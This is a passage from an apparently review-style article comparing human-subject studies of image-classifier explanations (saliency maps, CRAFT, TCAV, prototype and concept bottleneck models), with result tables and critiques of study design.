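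Faithfulness, measured by deleting the highlighted pixels, did not predict which maps would help people. Some of the methods that did best on the deletion test were among the least useful. Flaws in the deletion test may partly explain this, given Kumar and Ahuja's objections to such tests. Colin and colleagues found that usefulness was better predicted by how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. For example, a map that highlights a fox's ears is little help if both species have similar ears.

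### Adding concepts to the map

Concept explanations should help if people need to know what the network responds to as well as where. Fel and colleagues tested this on the same three tasks with CRAFT, ACE, and a version of CRAFT that shows the concepts for each class but doesn't mark them in individual photographs.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
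| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On the husky and wolf task, people trained with CRAFT correctly predicted the network's answer 94% of the time. Most of the advantage over Grad-CAM came from combining concepts with maps, since the concepts alone scored only 1.38. On the leaves, CRAFT beat SmoothGrad by only about one percentage point of accuracy, which could easily be chance with groups of about 30 people.

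The fox results count against the idea that people mainly lack information about what the network detects. CRAFT provides this information, yet its users were right only 52% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw no explanations. Perhaps the network has no simple rule for these two species that anyone could learn from 15 photographs. The concepts may also have been wrong or hard to interpret.

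Another weakness of the comparison is that the researchers apparently did not randomly assign people to the old and new methods. The figures for the saliency maps and for people without explanations are identical to those in the earlier study. Fel also helped to design the test. An independent group should repeat the husky task with CRAFT, Grad-CAM and no explanation, all at the same time.

### When learned concepts misled people

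In another experiment, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues asked people which properties a network uses (*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, 2022). They generated pictures of two invented animals made of blocks. One pair of legs pointed inwards on a "Peeky" and outwards on a "Stretchy". When the legs were ambiguous, the animal's colour helped to predict its class.

The researchers could vary one property at a time and see how the output changed. The network relied mainly on the legs, then on colour, and less on the shape of the blocks. Changing the background or the animal's posture sometimes flipped a prediction, but in no consistent direction.

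They recruited 240 people and analysed 192 valid responses. Each participant judged whether five properties were relevant to the network, using one of three aids:

- **Sorted grid.** Fifty pictures arranged by the network's logit, with no other explanation.
- **Counterfactuals.** Altered copies of a picture that show what would raise or lower the logit.
- **Learned concepts.** Rows of example pictures with the region for each concept highlighted.

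People were right 80.8% of the time with the grid, 84.5% with counterfactuals and 32.2% with concepts. Guessing would give 50%, so the concepts misled people. Of those who used the concepts, 81% said the background was relevant and more than half said the legs were irrelevant.

Sixt and colleagues had expected concepts to do worse than the grid because colour and shape occupy the same blocks, so highlighting the blocks can't distinguish between them. Participants expected a relevant property to be highlighted completely and consistently. One person dismissed the legs as irrelevant because the highlighting always covered at least the whole animal.

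The result is strong evidence against this way of presenting learned concepts, but weaker evidence against concepts in general. The five concepts correlated only weakly with the logit (0.21 to 0.34). Because the layer had negative activations, the researchers dropped the requirement that amounts be non-negative, although that requirement had made concepts easier to interpret in Zhang and colleagues' tests. TCAV with examples of red and blue animals would have tested for colour directly. The study also had no saliency group, and a saliency map would have had the same problem with overlapping properties.

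The sorted grid is a good first method for finding a bias because it requires only the model's outputs. However, only 59% of its users recognised that colour mattered, compared with 82% of those who used counterfactuals.

### Telling correct predictions from errors

People can also use an explanation to decide whether to accept a prediction. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), by a different group from TCAV, tested this with 950 people on Mechanical Turk, comparing heatmaps from Grad-CAM and BagNet with two prototype models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of an image. Prototype models compare parts of a photograph with patches from training images, so a prototype is somewhat like a learned concept without a name.

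In the main task, people saw a photograph of a bird and four candidate predictions, each with an explanation, and chose the prediction they thought was correct. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to use the explanations.

| Explanation | Chose correctly when the model was right | Accepted a wrong prediction shown alone |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 45.6% | 57.6% |
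| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% | 62.8% |

Random guessing would score 25% in the first column. Grad-CAM had the best score in that column, but when the model's prediction was wrong, people using Grad-CAM found the correct species only 26.4% of the time. The second column is from a separate task in which people saw one prediction at a time. Those using Grad-CAM accepted about two thirds of the wrong predictions, so its maps made errors look convincing too.

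These results don't show that heatmaps are better than concepts. The study used a different network for each type of explanation and left out class-wide explanations of trained networks, such as TCAV. The researchers also simplified the prototype models. People who saw ProtoTree made only the last two of up to ten decisions. Colin and colleagues object that such simplifications make comparisons unfair, because complexity adds to the effort of using an explanation. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that HIVE hides the activation values and sorts the prototypes by class, although many prototype models don't work that way.

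The participants valued explanations more than their results seem to justify. On average, they would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points for a high-risk one.

### Signals that nobody suspects

An auditor often needs to find a fault without knowing what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested saliency maps and TCAV in this situation. They trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm the fault, they added the tag, pattern or blur to pictures without it and counted how often the prediction switched to the associated class. They called a network flawed if this happened more than 85% of the time and normal if it happened less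 than 10% of the time.

When the researchers knew the signal, both saliency maps and TCAV could reveal the tag and the stripes, but neither reliably revealed the blur. Saliency maps also highlighted the tag for networks that did not use it, an error TCAV made less often.

Both approaches failed when the signal was unknown, because the tag was neither in the pictures being explained nor on the concept list. TCAV scores for the listed medical concepts did not differ detectably between flawed and normal networks.

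The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They warned some participants about possible spurious signals. The ratings ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and the table gives the medians.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
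|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only TCAV users who had been warned clearly rejected the flawed model. This fits the caption experiment, in which saliency maps conveyed the more important concept only 52% of the time. But TCAV's advantage is smaller than this suggests, because the median rating fell by one point between the normal and the flawed model for both SmoothGrad and TCAV, with or without a warning. Warned TCAV users rated the flawed model lower than SmoothGrad users did, but they also rated the normal model lower.

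This does not contradict the husky task, where people improved although nobody had told them about the background. In that task, the snow was visible in the training photographs, and people only had to predict the network's output, not decide whether relying on snow was a fault. The two judgments can differ, since people in Sixt and colleagues' pilot studies judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

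*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure of how well any type of explanation reveals an unknown spurious signal. It reaches a more hopeful conclusion, arguing that some methods may be effective, but a good score doesn't guarantee that a person would notice the signal.

### Working with a concept bottleneck model

Concept bottleneck models let people correct the concepts as well as read them. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps with real decisions. Twelve dermatology practitioners each diagnosed ten skin images as melanoma or a harmless growth. They could change the model's concept scores with sliders and see how the prediction changed. Half of them also saw saliency maps.

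The practitioners with saliency maps were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for those without. With six people in each group, the difference was four answers out of 60 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

The model was right on only seven of the ten images. When practitioners left the concept scores alone, they agreed with it 82% of the time, which Furby and colleagues interpret as too much trust. When they changed the scores with the sliders, they agreed with the original prediction 66% of the time. This comparison doesn't show that the sliders made practitioners more careful, because they chose when to use them and may have done so mainly when they already doubted the model.

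In a second experiment, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model. The eight groups differed in the model's accuracy (99% or 81%) and in whether players saw the advice alone, with concepts, with adjustable concepts, or with adjustable concepts and saliency maps. Players agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves where they changed concepts and on 77.1% of the other moves.

Some of this closer agreement comes from how the researchers counted it. A move counted as agreement if it matched the model's advice from either before or after a player changed the concepts, so changing them gave players more chances to match. Agreement with the original advice was almost the same in both cases, at 76.7% and 77.1%.

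Seeing concepts without being able to change them significantly improved the players' accuracy, from 84.6% to 91.0% with the better model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the worse one. This evidence is weak because the p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.08. Changing concepts did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.27), and saliency maps had no consistent effect on it.

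A larger study by Bogani, Debole and colleagues, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (September 2026), analysed the answers of 705 people who either classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent or decided which of two species a sparrow belonged to. The models used only six concepts, far below the limit of 32 that most people preferred in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study. In both tasks, the model was right on eight of the ten items each person saw.

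| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from seeing the model's prediction. Adding concepts raised accuracy by another two to four percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant in either task. In the email task, concepts did help people notice the model's errors. When the model was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the prediction.

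About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy for adjustable concepts on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the prediction alone (p = 0.049). Excluding people from only one group undoes the random assignment, since those who remain may be more diligent. Bogani and colleagues point out that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, so diligence probably isn't the whole explanation. They suggest that concepts help most when the task feels difficult and the concepts are easy to see, as with the markings on a sparrow.

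### Why the results conflict

Most of these studies used short tasks, often with two classes, and most participants were not experts on the subject. Two classes make a simple rule such as "snow means wolf" easy to learn, and the benefit may not carry over to a classifier with hundreds of classes. The studies differ more in what participants had to do and what the explanations were compared with.

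| Study | What people had to do | Explanation visible while answering | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues, Fel and colleagues | Predict the model's output | No | Training without explanations |
| Sixt and colleagues | Name the properties the model uses | Yes | Pictures sorted by logit |
| Kim, Meister and colleagues | Find the correct prediction | Yes | Guessing |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Decide whether to recommend the model | Yes | Predictions only |
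| Furby and colleagues | Diagnose skin images or play blackjack | Yes | Other explanations; for players, also advice only |
| Bogani and colleagues | Classify emails or birds | Yes | No help, or predictions only |

Hiding the explanation during the test forces people to learn a general rule. This suits CRAFT because it shows what matters across a class. Colin and colleagues hide the explanation because seeing it can reveal the prediction, as the single-image scores may have done in Schrouff and colleagues' study. But a doctor would normally see the explanation while making a decision, so studies of decisions are more realistic when they show it.

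An explanation's usefulness also depends on whether the task is to predict the model's output or to find the true answer. Someone who learns that a network uses snow to identify wolves can predict its mistakes, which raises the utility score. That knowledge is not enough to classify the animal correctly, because they must also realise that snow is a bad reason and know what a wolf looks like.

Few of the studies compare saliency maps with concept-based explanations fairly. Adebayo and colleagues tested both in one experiment, while the CRAFT comparison combines results from two experiments. Furby and colleagues added saliency maps to concepts but had no group with saliency maps alone.

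Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not be enough. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (March 2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues showed 200 people line graphs with highlighted sections and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each graph. They had written the AI's rule themselves, so they could control exactly how much of the highlighting was correct. People did worse when 70% or 55% of it was correct than when all of it was. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

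Even when the highlighting was fully correct, only some participants predicted the AI's output well above chance. Some of those who predicted accurately still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Studies should therefore ask people to describe the pattern as well as predict the output, and report how many people succeeded as well as the average score.

Some researchers now use language models in place of participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) repeated and extended an automated test of this kind for concept explanations and found that language models can bypass the explanations, so a high score may reflect the language model's prior knowledge of the task. Studies with human participants can be inexpensive. Kim, Meister and colleagues paid $70 for a Grad-CAM study with 50 people, although designing the task took much more effort.
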